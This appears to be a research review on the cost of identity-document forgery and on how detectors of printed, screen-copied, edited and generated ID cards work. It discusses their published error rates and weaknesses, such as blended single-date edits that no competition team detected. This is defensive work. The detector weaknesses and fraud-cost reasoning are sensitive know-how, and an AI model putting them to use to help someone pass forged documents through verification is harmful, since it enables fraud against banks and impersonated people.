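Suppose a verified account is worth $300 to a fraudster. If each forgery costs $150, half of the attempts must succeed for the fraudster to break even. At $15, one success in 20 is enough, and at OnlyFake's bulk price of $1.50, one in 200 is enough.

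These rates are low compared with the one in ten false documents that NIST lets an automated check accept. If there were no other obstacles, the buyer of a $15 forgery would get back an average of $30 against a detector exactly at that limit. Even if the detector accepted only 1% of forgeries, the bulk buyer would get back an average of $3 for every $1.50 he spent.

The fraudster may also have to defeat the face check, where NIST's limit for deliberate attacks is just under 7%. If both checks performed at their limits and were independent, he would succeed about 0.7% of the time (0.10 × 0.07), making the average attempt worth about $2.10. Before any other expense, the $15 forgery would lose money and the $1.50 one would make about $0.60. He can avoid the face attack by putting his own face on the card, but that gives the bank a picture of him.

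Forgers have other expenses, too. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a man in Spain whom police accuse of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He was trying to obtain digital certificates, which people in Spain use to sign documents online. He allegedly had forged documents, altered photographs, deepfake software and a custom lighting rig for live video checks. Investigators also linked him to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. That is over eight lines for each alleged attempt, though he may have had other uses for them. Police caught him after his face-changing software briefly failed and the verification camera captured his real face.

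Suppose that phone numbers, devices and stolen personal data add $30 to each attempt. This is another made-up figure, but it changes the picture a good deal:

| Price of the forgery | Break-even pass rate, forgery only | Break-even pass rate with $30 of other costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150 | 50% | 60% |
| $15 | 5% | 15% |
| $1.50 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Free | 0% | 10% |

The fall from $150 to $15 makes a large difference in both columns. Below $15, other costs dominate, so going from $1.50 to nothing lowers the break-even rate by only half a percentage point. A free image from a chatbot may therefore not give someone who already buys in bulk much more incentive. It matters more to a person who wouldn't know where to find a seller or wouldn't trust one.

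Cashing out also reduces the value. The bank may freeze the account before any money leaves, and an accomplice who moves the money will want a share. If these losses halve the value to $150, every break-even rate in the table doubles, and the $150 forgery can no longer make a profit even if it always passes. This also suggests why a defender should look beyond the document check. Adding $30 to the cost of each attempt, by any means, deters the bulk buyer more than doubling the price of his forgeries.

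In the model, every attempt requires a separate purchase. A fraudster who can submit the same image to several companies, or to one company repeatedly, pays less per attempt.

### What the growth figures count

If forgery has become cheaper, there should be more of it. Most published figures come from firms that sell detection, and they count what those firms caught. In its November 2026 announcement of a yearly fraud report, Entrust (2026) said that "sophisticated" document fraud had grown twentyfold and "advanced" document fraud had tripled. Deepfake detections rose 165% from the previous year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026), which summarizes news coverage of the same report.

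Growth like this can come from more fraud, more customers or better detection. A vendor might check a million documents in one year, 10,000 of them forged, and catch half of the forgeries. The next year it checks two million, 20,000 of them forged, and catches 80% of the forgeries with a better detector. The number it catches has risen by 220%, from 5,000 to 16,000, although the share of documents that are forged is still 1%. Dividing by the number of checks removes the effect of new customers, but the resulting rate still rises by 60%, from 0.5% to 0.8%, because of the better detector.

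Large multiples can also mislead because they may start from almost nothing. A twentyfold rise could take a kind of fraud from one document in 100,000 to one in 5,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 50, and a bank would respond very differently to the two. Sophisticated forgeries are also harder to count consistently than expired passports, since someone has to decide which forgeries are sophisticated. A detector that gets better at recognizing skilled work will tend to put more forgeries in that group.

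Other vendors report the rate of fraud instead of its growth. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) finds fraud in 22.49% of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of 2026. Cryptocurrency exchanges attract fraudsters, so the figure shouldn't be applied to banks in general. It also probably counts attempts, not people, and one person can make dozens, as the man in Spain allegedly did. Some of those flagged may also be honest customers, since a strict detector can reject many genuine cards.

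Vendors see far more attempted fraud than anyone else, so their figures are useful evidence, though more about the kinds of attack that have appeared than about how much fraud has grown. A vendor could fairly easily distinguish a rise in fraud from better detection by running its new detector on a sample of last year's submissions. If the new detector finds many forgeries that the old one missed, better detection accounts for at least part of the reported growth.

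Official sources support the direction of the trend but do not measure its size. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert on fraud schemes that use deepfake media. FinCEN said banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, particularly false identity documents that criminals had altered or created with generative AI to get past identity checks. The alert listed warning signs, such as a customer whose identity documents are inconsistent with each other, but gave no count of cases. FinCEN also asked banks to label such reports with a specific term, which will make later counts possible. Those counts may rise partly because more banks learn to use the label.

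Consumers lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to US Federal Trade Commission data cited in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). That total covers consumer fraud of every kind, including much that involves no identity document, so it can't show whether one category of forgery rose twentyfold. Fraud can also increase without an increase in forgery. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by the identity firm Socure suggesting that AI is drawing more consumers into committing fraud, and that offenders get past traditional checks by using genuine identities.

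## Detecting printed copies, screen copies and altered cards

A printed or screen copy of a genuine card has the right content, so software has to detect the copy from fine detail that copying removed or added.

A scanner loses some detail because it samples the card at a limited number of points. At 600 dots per inch, the points are 42 micrometers apart. Recording a repeating line takes at least two points per repeat, so the scan loses any lines that repeat more often than every 85 micrometers. If a phone takes a picture 4,032 pixels wide and the card fills 80% of the width, each pixel covers about 27 micrometers of the card, so a sharp picture could show lines that repeat every 53 micrometers. Background lines that repeat every 53 to 85 micrometers can therefore appear in a photo of the genuine card but not in a photo of the copy, though blur often removes them from both.

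A printed copy has halftone dots and the texture of paper instead of plastic. Laminating it covers the paper but adds glossy reflections. An altered card is harder to detect in one respect, because most of its surface is genuine. The survey *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019) notes that forgers usually find it easier to replace small parts of a real document than to prepare a whole one. If someone has covered the birth date with printed paper, the color and texture change only in that place, and the edge of the paper may be visible.

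### How a Fourier transform exposes moiré

Moiré appears because a camera measures brightness only at its pixels. In the earlier example, where the bands repeated every 11 pixels, the screen's grid repeats ten times over that distance on the sensor. Its brightness along a row follows cos(2π · 10*x*/11). At pixel number *n*, the camera records

cos(2π · 10*n*/11) = cos(2π*n* − 2π*n*/11) = cos(2π*n*/11),

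because whole turns don't change a cosine. The right-hand side is a wave that repeats only once in 11 pixels. Pixels 0 to 5 record 1.00, 0.84, 0.42, −0.14, −0.65 and −0.96, a smooth fall from light to dark, although the screen's own grid has gone through more than four cycles over that distance.

These bands may be too faint to see, but a Fourier transform can reveal them. It describes a picture as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one, so a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture becomes a single sharp peak. Suppose a picture is 1,100 pixels square, with bands that repeat every 11 pixels and vary by one gray level either side of the average, while random grain varies by about five. The grain hides the bands from a viewer. In the transform, all 1.21 million pixels contribute to the bands' peak, which appears at 100 cycles across the picture and reaches 1,100² × ½ =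 605,000. The grain mostly cancels out, with a typical strength of 1,100 × 5 = 5,500 at any one frequency, so the peak is 110 times as strong as the grain around it.

Printer dots produce peaks for the same reason. So do the regular background patterns on some genuine cards, so the software needs a reference transform from a genuine card of the same type. Moiré can also be absent from a screen copy. In *FakeIDet*, Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues (2025) used a high-resolution display for their test copies and took care to avoid moiré, so that their detector had to rely on subtler traces.

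### From photograph to score

Most current detectors learn from labeled examples which patterns distinguish copies from genuine cards, rather than using a separate rule for each trace. *Can Foundation Models Generalise the Presentation Attack Detection Capabilities on ID Cards?* (Tapia and Busch, 2025) describes a typical sequence.

An object detector first finds the card and crops the image to it, so that the table or the applicant's hand can't influence the result. The software then resizes the crop to the size the neural network accepts, often 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing can destroy evidence. A card that was about 3,200 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 14, and bands that repeated every 11 pixels now repeat in less than one, so they mostly average out. Pahor, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Less Learning, More Detection*, describe this loss of fine detail as a possible weakness of detectors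 that examine the whole card at once.

Next the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, that summarize its patterns. Older systems used features that people designed. *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2024) describes one such system, built by Berenguel and colleagues for detecting scanned and reprinted Spanish documents. It measured texture in selected regions, classified each region, and combined the results into a verdict. A neural network learns its own features, which can capture traces nobody thought to measure but are harder to explain to a rejected customer.

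The last step is the score. The software multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a number *z*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The detector gives each card a score *p* between 0 and 1, where 1 means genuine. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of −ln *p* for genuine cards and −ln(1 − *p*) for attacks. A genuine card that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on what the detector learns.

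### Two stages for two kinds of evidence

In 2021 Gonzalez and colleagues used two networks, because a pasted portrait leaves evidence in one part of the card, while a print or screen copy leaves it nearly everywhere. The first network checks for pasted parts. Cards that pass go to the second, which checks for signs of a print or a screen.

Gonzalez and Tapia (2023), in *Improving Presentation Attack Detection for ID Cards on Remote Verification Systems*, developed a later version with 190,000 images of real Chilean cards. It uses MobileNetV2, a network small enough to run on a phone. They added wholly synthetic cards, which the first stage handles, and copies printed on plastic, which the second handles. According to Muñoz-Haro, Tolosana and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Detection of Fake Identity Documents*, the two stages together rejected 0.92% of genuine cards (the BPCER100) at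 the threshold where 1% of attacks get through.

A genuine card has to pass both stages, so adding a second stage can increase wrongful rejections. If each stage wrongly rejects 1% of genuine cards and their errors are independent, the whole system rejects 1.99%. The 0.92% result shows that the rate can stay low in favorable conditions. But the cards all came from one country, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the images are private. The winner of the second ID-card competition did far worse on cards from four countries.

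### Holograms in video

Video can help distinguish a genuine hologram from a printed picture of one, because a genuine hologram changes as the applicant tilts the card while the printed picture keeps the same colors. A single photograph can't show this change.

The software first lines up the frames so that each pixel always shows the same spot on the card, then measures how the color at each spot varies. Kada and colleagues used these color statistics to mark the pixels that belong to a hologram. Their method can detect a hologram but can't verify that it is the right one.

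*Weakly Supervised Training for Hologram Verification in Identity Documents* (2024) presents a method that learns from videos without labels for the hologram's appearance in every frame. A network turns each frame into a list of numbers, called features, and the software measures the distance between two frames as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. In a made-up example with two numbers per list, frames at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 0.4 apart, which suggests a changing hologram, while frames at (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2) are 0.02 apart, which suggests a static copy. The training also has to stop the network from relying on the holder's portrait, which is visible through the transparent hologram.

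This method outperformed an earlier one on public test videos, but *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (2026) reports that it responds to any hologram, including a wrong one. A forger might pass by covering a card with some other shiny film. To detect this, the software would have to compare the sequence of colors and shapes with that of the issuer's hologram, which requires reference videos for every type of card. The public videos also show mock documents made from templates, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works on worn, genuine cards. A genuine card may also look static if the room is too dark for the hologram to show.

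### What pretrained vision models added

A network trained only on ID cards needs many examples, which privacy law makes hard to get. Researchers have therefore used networks already trained on general images. CLIP learned by matching 400 million images to text. DINOv2 learned without labels, by producing matching numerical descriptions of a whole image and of small pieces of it. Training on pieces may suit forgery detection, because the evidence is often in a small part of the card.

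Tapia and Busch tested both on 40,947 images from a private Chilean dataset. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only the final scoring step. To imitate an unfamiliar attack, they removed one attack type from training, then tested on it. An altered card here is one with parts pasted in from another card. ResNet101, an older network trained on ordinary labeled photographs, is included for comparison.

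| Fixed network | EER, altered cards | EER, printed copies | EER, screen copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 4.33% | 15.82% | 15.19% |
| CLIP (best version) | 12.93% | 21.17% | 21.01% |
| ResNet101 | 13.77% | 24.80% | 24.02% |

DINOv2 was clearly better than the others, but still too weak to use alone against an unfamiliar kind of copy. Accepting only 1% of printed copies would have meant rejecting 71% of the genuine cards. Its advantage also shrank when the training data included all three types of attack. Its EER was then 6.33%, while a smaller network that Tapia and Busch retrained in full reached 5.45%. A company with thousands of suitable images may gain little accuracy from DINOv2, though using it would save computing time.

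They also tried IDNet, a public dataset of artificial cards with digital edits such as swapped portraits. DINOv2 alone had an EER of 27.86% on this dataset. Averaging its scores with those of DenseNet121, an older type of network, lowered the EER to 8.25%. They attribute the gain to DINOv2 detecting local traces and DenseNet121 detecting more global ones.

The size of that fall is questionable. The comparison lists an EER of 15.65% for DenseNet121 alone, but that is its result on the Chilean cards. With the same kind of training, its EER on IDNet was 37.24%. If each detector's scores follow bell curves and their errors are independent, combining detectors with EERs of 27.86% and 37.24% should give an EER of about 25%. The combination therefore probably used a fully retrained DenseNet121. But every fully retrained network had an EER under 1% on IDNet, so in that case DenseNet121 would have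 done better without DINOv2. IDNet also contains no printed or screen copies, so the result doesn't show how well the combination detects them.

### Small patches of real Spanish cards

*Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection*, a systematic review by Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues (2025), identifies lack of data as one of the field's basic limits. FakeIDet is an attempt to get around it. A bank could black out the personal fields on its customers' cards, cut the rest into small squares, shuffle them and discard some at random. It could then share the remaining squares without revealing anyone's identity. Using small squares also preserves detail, because enlarging a 64-pixel patch to fit the network keeps the fine traces that shrinking a whole card destroys.

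Muñoz-Haro and colleagues tested the idea on 30 real Spanish cards and copies of them. With DINOv2, the EER was 14.98% for single 64-pixel patches and zero after averaging the scores of all the patches from a card. Averaging helps because the errors partly cancel. If nine patches each had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Patches from one photograph share the same light and camera, so the real benefit is smaller.

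The zero comes from only 12 test documents, six of them genuine. A detector that wrongly rejected 39% of genuine cards would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistake on six. Networks that examined whole cards had much higher EERs, from 33% to 46%, but they had only 48 documents to learn from, while the same documents yielded thousands of patches. The result suggests that patches help when data is scarce, but it is weaker evidence that they would beat the 190,000-image Chilean system.

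The team's second dataset contains 47 cards, photographed with three phones under varied lighting. It is the first public dataset to include cards with printed paper laid over some fields. Its 922,057 patches come from 1,000 photographs, each with two levels of blacking out, so it holds much less data than the patch count suggests. The accompanying detector, FakeIDet2, learns how much weight to give each patch instead of taking a plain average.

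Pahor and colleagues then asked whether all this training was necessary. Their detector, PADCore, leaves the pretrained network unchanged. It sorts the patch features of each class into clusters, keeps each cluster's average, and fits a simple linear classifier to those averages. Training takes under four minutes, compared with one to eight hours for FakeIDet2. The researchers combined features from several layers of a newer model, DINOv3, because pasted fields were easiest to detect in the middle layers and screen copies in the later ones.

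| Test | FakeIDet2, EER | PADCore, EER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish cards, all attack types in training | 8.64% | 3.8% |
| Screen copies, none in training | 36.00% | 17.9% |
| Printed copies, none in training | 6.77% | 33.8% |
| Pasted fields, none in training | 50.96% | 49.8% |
| Korean cards (KID34K) | 14.47% | 4.73% |
| Mock cards from several countries (DLC-2021) | 9.56% | 18.08% |

An EER of 50% is no better than chance, so neither detector recognized pasted fields without having seen examples. This is surprising because the pasted pieces came from printed copies, which were in the training data. The detectors may have missed them partly because they cover so little of the card. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues' patch counts imply about 15 pasted patches per altered card, compared with 224 patches for a genuine card. If a detector gave those 15 a score of 0 (certainly an attack) and the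 other 209 a score of 1 (certainly genuine), the card's average would still be 0.93.

PADCore did poorly on DLC-2021 largely because of screen copies, for which its EER was 27.61%. It was trained on screen copies from one high-quality laptop display, and Pahor and colleagues think the lower-quality screens in DLC-2021 produced different moiré and pixel patterns.

For the last two rows of the table, the testers took the genuine examples from the Spanish dataset and only the attacks from KID34K and DLC-2021, because neither of those contains officially issued cards. Differences in camera and card type could therefore help a detector separate the two groups, so these EERs may be too low. They also don't measure how many genuine Korean cards either detector would reject.

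### Adapting to a new country from a few examples

A company that enters a new market may have only a handful of local cards. Rocamora, Espín and Tapia (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning*, adapted a detector for Spanish and Chilean cards to a new country using five identities from that country. Their network turns each picture into features and averages the features of genuine cards into one "prototype" and those of screen copies into another. It assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer prototype. If a card is at distance 1 from the genuine prototype and 2 from the screen prototype, its probability of being genuine is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%. Training moves each picture's features closer to the right prototype and away from the wrong one.

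Adding five Costa Rican identities reduced the equal error rate (EER) on Costa Rican cards from 19.52% to 5.32%, and adding five Argentine identities reduced it on Argentine cards from 14.64% to 2.11%. Validation used another five identities each time, so each country required ten in total. Cards from one country did not help with the other. Adding Argentine cards raised the Costa Rican EER to 24.12%, and adding Costa Rican cards left the Argentine EER almost unchanged at 14.55%.

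All the attacks in this test were screen copies, and Rocamora and colleagues had printed the "genuine" cards on plastic themselves. Gonzalez and Tapia counted such cards as attacks. The adapted detector learned to distinguish a plastic card from a picture of one on a screen, which would have given it no basis for rejecting a forgery printed on plastic.

In 2026 the same three researchers published a follow-up that extended a Chilean system to Nicaragua, Honduras and El Salvador. Facephi, the identity-verification company that employs two of them, says that 50 samples were enough and that accuracy remained very high. In the announcement, the company doesn't give an error rate or say whether adding one country made the detector worse on another, as happened with Costa Rica.

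## Detecting edited, generated and injected images

Suppose a forger photographs his own driver's license, changes the birth date in the image file and submits the file directly to a bank. The image isn't a printed or screen copy and has no halftone dots or moiré, so a detector of such copies will probably score it as genuine. Das and colleagues conclude that methods that depend on physical traces are fundamentally insufficient against such files. The remaining evidence is in the file itself and in how it reached the bank.

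### How TruFor finds an edit

An edit can break the faint pattern that a camera leaves across a picture. The pattern comes from small imperfections in the sensor, from software that processes colors by the same rules across the whole image, and from JPEG compression, which works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A region pasted from another JPEG file, for example, has its own grid of blocks. Only one of the 64 possible offsets between the two grids aligns them, so a region pasted at a random position is misaligned 63 times out of 64.

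Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, built a general detector of edited images on this principle. Its first network turns the photograph into a noise map of the same size, which suppresses the subject and keeps the traces. The network learned from 24,757 unedited photographs taken with 1,475 camera models. Training cuts these into small patches and puts them through up to 512 different combinations of resizing, compression and other processing. Two patches should get similar noise maps only if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and a processing history. For each patch, the penalty is

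−ln(Σ_matching e^(−*d*) / Σ_all e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the squared distance between its noise map and that of another patch. Say there is one matching patch at *d* = 0.5 and two others at 3 and 4. The penalty is then 0.11. If the matching patch were at 3 and one of the others at 0.5, it would be 2.61. This step uses no forgeries, so it isn't tied to any particular editing program.

A second network takes both the photograph and the noise map and gives each pixel an anomaly value, which is high where the pixel seems out of place. This network did learn from forgeries, with the altered pixels marked.

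Genuine pictures also contain odd regions, such as glare on a card, so TruFor estimates how far to trust the anomaly value at each pixel. The training target for this confidence value is

*t* = (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*) + *ga*,

where *a* is the anomaly value and *g* is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for a genuine one. A genuine pixel with an anomaly value of 0.9 has a target of only 0.1, which teaches the network to distrust anomalies of that kind.

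Finally, TruFor reduces the two maps to one score for the image. It calculates the average, maximum, minimum and mean square of the anomaly values, weighted by confidence, and the same four statistics for the confidence map, then passes all eight numbers to a classifier. In a made-up example, a card is divided into 100 equal blocks, three with an anomaly value of 0.9 and the rest with 0.1. The plain average is 0.124, whether the three blocks contain a changed name or a patch of glare. If the confidence is 0.1 for the glare and 1 everywhere else, the weighted average is 0.102 for the card with glare and 0.124 for the card with the changed name. The difference is small because three blocks are a small part of the card, and a birth date may cover even less.

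TruFor relies on a contrast between the altered region and the rest of the picture. A wholly generated image may have no such contrast, and Guillaro and colleagues designed the method for locally edited pictures. Resizing and recompression can also erase the traces that TruFor detects, although training on images processed in varied ways makes its noise map more robust to these changes.

### FantasyID

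A fair test of this method needs cards photographed with a real camera. A further problem with several older public datasets is that even their "genuine" images contain an edit, because their makers started with specimen documents and digitally removed the word "specimen".

Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, avoided this by inventing the cards. They drew 13 designs in ten languages, filled them with random personal details and portraits of real people from public collections, and printed 362 cards on plastic. They captured each card with two phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images.

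For training and validation, they then swapped the face and replaced some of the text in 786 images, making two versions of each, for a total of 1,572 forgeries. The test set has 300 genuine images of new cards and 1,085 forgeries, each with either a new face or new text. These forgeries represent files that an attacker submits without using the camera.

Korshunov and colleagues tested four existing detectors without retraining them. They set each detector's threshold to accept 10% of the forgeries in the validation images, then applied it to the test images. The text column below shows results for new text on card designs from the training and validation set.

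| Detector | Genuine images rejected | Altered text accepted | Swapped faces accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruFor | 62.0% | 0.1% | 34.7% |
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| FatFormer | 92.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% |

MMFusion extends TruFor. UniFD and FatFormer are based on CLIP and came from research on wholly generated images. They shrink each picture to about 224 pixels, which removes most of the evidence around small text.

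Although 62% of genuine cards were rejected, most of the problem with detecting altered text was the threshold. TruFor's area under the curve (AUC) for these edits was 99.5%. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random genuine image as more genuine than a random forgery, and at 99.5%, a threshold chosen for these cards would have separated nearly all the text edits from the genuine images. A bank can't count on choosing such a threshold, since it has to set one before it sees the forgeries. For swapped faces the AUC was 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so no threshold would have separated them well. Korshunov and colleagues attribute the difference to the borders. The text edits resembled a cut and paste, whereas the face-swapping program blurred the edge of the new face into its surroundings.

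### EdgeDoc and a shortcut in the data

In *EdgeDoc*, George and Marcel (2025) adapted the noise method to identity cards. They had few cards to train on, so they left TruFor's noise extractor unchanged and trained a small new network on its noise map and the picture's green channel. The network produces a score for the card and a mask of the altered pixels. During training, errors in the mask count three times as much as errors in the score.

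On the validation cards EdgeDoc made no mistakes at all. Its F1 score was 1.00. F1 for forgeries is

F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of forgeries caught, *FP* the number of genuine cards rejected and *FN* the number of forgeries missed. On FantasyID's test cards EdgeDoc scored 0.43 (an average of this measure for forgeries and the equivalent for genuine cards).

One possible reason is that the dataset's genuine and forged images were compressed differently. A team from Sun Yat-sen University noticed that FantasyID's genuine images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones 75. *TwoHead-SwinFPN* (Naseeb, Cheema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the genuine files averaged 1.15 megabytes (about 0.25 bytes per pixel) and the forged ones 0.41 megabytes (about 0.09), although their dimensions were nearly the same. A detector could therefore do well on the validation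 cards by measuring compression, while learning very little about forgery. Naseeb and colleagues suggest using the difference as extra evidence, but a forger can save a file at any quality.

EdgeDoc had probably learned more than this. When George and Marcel combined its scores with TruFor's, F1 on the test cards rose to 0.96, from 0.81 for TruFor alone. A useless detector couldn't have added that much. EdgeDoc may have put the cards in roughly the right order while most of its scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold, but this is a guess that I can't check from the F1 scores alone.

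### The DeepID challenge

George and Marcel's test results come from DeepID, a 2025 competition that the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland ran with the identity-verification company PXL Vision. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues report in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* that 26 teams took part. The organizers tested every entry on the FantasyID test images and on a private set, which no competitor saw, of 20,000 genuine and altered images of real identity documents. Entries in the detection track gave each image a score, with the threshold between genuine and altered fixed at 0.5, and entries in the localization track marked the altered pixels. The private set counted for 70% of the final score.

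Only six teams beat TruFor in detection:

| Team | F1, invented cards | F1, real documents | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG (EdgeDoc with TruFor) | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| Hardik | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.712 |
| Reagvis | 0.816 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| TruFor, unmodified | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

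These scores look better than they are. The organizers averaged the F1 scores for genuine and forged images, weighted by the number of each. On the invented cards, a detector that rejected everything would catch all 1,085 forgeries and wrongly reject all 300 genuine images. Its F1 would be 2,170/2,470 = 0.879 for forgeries and zero for genuine images, for a weighted average of 0.688. The final ranking in DeepID's *The Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (2025) lists two entries at 0.688, so they presumably rejected everything. Both scored 0.655 on the real documents. If they rejected everything there too, TruFor's 0.662 was hardly better than rejecting every image, and UAM-Biometrics's 0.788 is more impressive than it first appears.

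Sunlight, the team from Sun Yat-sen University, trained several models on ordinary photographs, each on one kind of edit, and used them to teach a single model. It then adapted that model to FantasyID, varying the compression at random to make file quality a less useful clue. The final model was almost perfect on invented cards but only fourth best on real documents among the entries in the final ranking.

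UAM-Biometrics, from Madrid, retrained TruFor on FantasyID with a penalty for moving its internal features too far from the original network's. This seems to have preserved more of what TruFor had learned from ordinary photographs, but greatly lowered its score on the invented cards. Incode, which came second on the real documents, had already trained its own models on about 100,000 images of identity documents. Invented cards are evidently useful for training, but a team that chose its detector only by scores on them would have chosen the wrong one.

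The forgeries that were hardest to detect changed one field on a real document: the birth date, expiry date, first name or last name. The organizers had adapted the text generator to these documents and blended the edges of the new text into the background. No team did better than chance on them. The altered area was tiny, and the blending removed the sharp borders that TruFor and the detectors based on it depend on. This is a serious failure because a fraudster who wants to appear older or use an expired card needs to change only one date.

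Localization was no easier. Four teams beat TruFor's total of 0.616, led by Sunlight with 0.737 and UAM-Biometrics with 0.716. A detector that never marked anything would score 0.5, because the organizers' formula would give it 1 for every genuine image and 0 for every forgery, and the two groups count equally. Korshunov and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the marked pixels and the altered ones, which is 1 for a perfect mask and about 0 for a random one. For the blended single-field edits, the correlation was close to 0 for every team, so those masks would not have helped a human reviewer find the edits.

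TruFor's localization total rose to 0.700 when the VISION team fed it images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 512 by 512.

### Examining one field at a time

If a small edit is hard to detect in an image of a whole card, a detector can examine the fields separately. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* presents FLiD, which finds the portrait and text fields, scores each one, and gives the card the lowest score. If five fields score 0.9 and an altered one scores 0.2, the average is 0.78, which suggests a genuine card, but the minimum is 0.2. As with the two-stage detector for Chilean cards, the extra tests can cause more genuine cards to be rejected. If each of five fields had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 23% of genuine cards would fail.

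The FLiD researchers compared it on FantasyID with a network that examines the whole card, of the kind Gonzalez and Tapia used:

| Altered part | EER, whole card | EER, FLiD | BPCER10, FLiD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 53.4% | 24.7% | 43.0% |
| Text | 47.5% | 18.5% | 27.0% |
| Face and text | 51.2% | 23.2% | 46.9% |

The whole-card network did no better than chance, but it was trained from scratch on only a few hundred cards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would do with a company's data. FLiD was also more accurate than TruFor, by 4.7 percentage points on text and 10.7 on faces, but only FLiD had been trained on FantasyID.

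FLiD's errors on text came mostly from locating the fields incorrectly. When people marked the fields by hand, the EER for altered text fell from 18.5% to 1.0%. With one box around all the text, it was 35.8%. Better field detection, a fairly ordinary engineering improvement, might help more here than a better forgery detector. FLiD was tested only on FantasyID, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for blended edits on real documents.

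Naseeb and colleagues' network examines the whole card and produces a score and a mask of the altered areas. On 459 validation images, it caught 280 of 306 forgeries but wrongly rejected 46 of 153 genuine images, or 30%. Subtle text edits in low-contrast areas made up 38% of the forgeries it missed, and well-blended face swaps made up another 31%. Its masks overlapped the altered areas by 57% on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so many masks were either very good or nearly useless. EdgeDoc made no errors on a validation set of the same design, but it worked at full resolution with a noise map, while this network shrank every card to 512 by 512 pixels.

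### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It can read the card as well as examine its pixels. *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on 786 genuine FantasyID images and 786 with altered text, asking whether anyone had changed the text.

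The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for TruFor and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-VL, the best open model. FakeShield and SIDA, which other researchers had trained specifically to find edited images, scored 0.51 and 0.34, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 0.33. Both models had been trained mainly on edited scenes and objects, where the altered area is usually larger than a line of text.

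GPT-4o's advantage depended heavily on image size and also on the wording of the instructions. At low resolution its score fell to 0.62, and TruFor's fell to 0.42. With shorter instructions, GPT-4o called every card altered, apparently because the cards were invented. The researchers had to tell it that the cards were artificial and that it should ignore printing flaws. A bank checking real licenses wouldn't need to add that explanation, but a detector this sensitive to wording needs careful testing before anyone relies on it. GPT-4o also answered only yes or no, so a bank couldn't adjust a threshold to trade missed forgeries against false alarms.

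In one case GPT-4o detected that a card's expiry date, in 1977, came before the holder's birth in 1991. TruFor analyzes pixels, so it can't detect this kind of contradiction. A few lines of ordinary software could also catch it, once the dates have been read correctly. Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but Vidit and colleagues' test doesn't include the blended edits that defeated every DeepID team on real documents.

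*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested four multimodal models outside identity checks, on 200 authentic pictures of legal evidence and 1,200 generated ones. The models were excellent at confirming authentic pictures but kept missing sophisticated fakes. People did slightly better than chance. A bank using a model that made these errors would get few complaints from honest customers, so it could think the model was working well.

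### Wholly generated pictures of documents

A wholly generated document may have no break in its noise to detect. Other detectors look for traces of the generator itself, but they have mostly been trained on photographs of people, animals and scenes. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such detectors work on documents. They ran 545 photographs of books, receipts, tickets and similar documents, and the same number of ordinary photographs, through the same generators.

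With the threshold set to accept 95% of authentic images, the detector DDA caught 72.7% of the generated ordinary pictures but only 59.4% of the generated documents. Another detector, B-Free, caught 65.3% of the pictures and 51.5% of the documents. Across six detectors, the average AUC was about seven percentage points lower for documents. Both groups were made with the same generators and settings, so the content of the images is the most likely cause of the difference.

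The traces were also less evenly spread in documents. Large plain areas held little evidence, and areas with a moderate amount of text were easier to classify than areas with none. Many detectors examine only the center of a picture, which on a document may be mostly blank. Identity cards have patterned backgrounds and little blank space, so the drop might be smaller for them, but their small text might also make it larger. Fu and colleagues didn't test identity cards specifically, though Das and colleagues found that public models also did poorly on unfamiliar synthetic cards.

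### Checking how the image was captured

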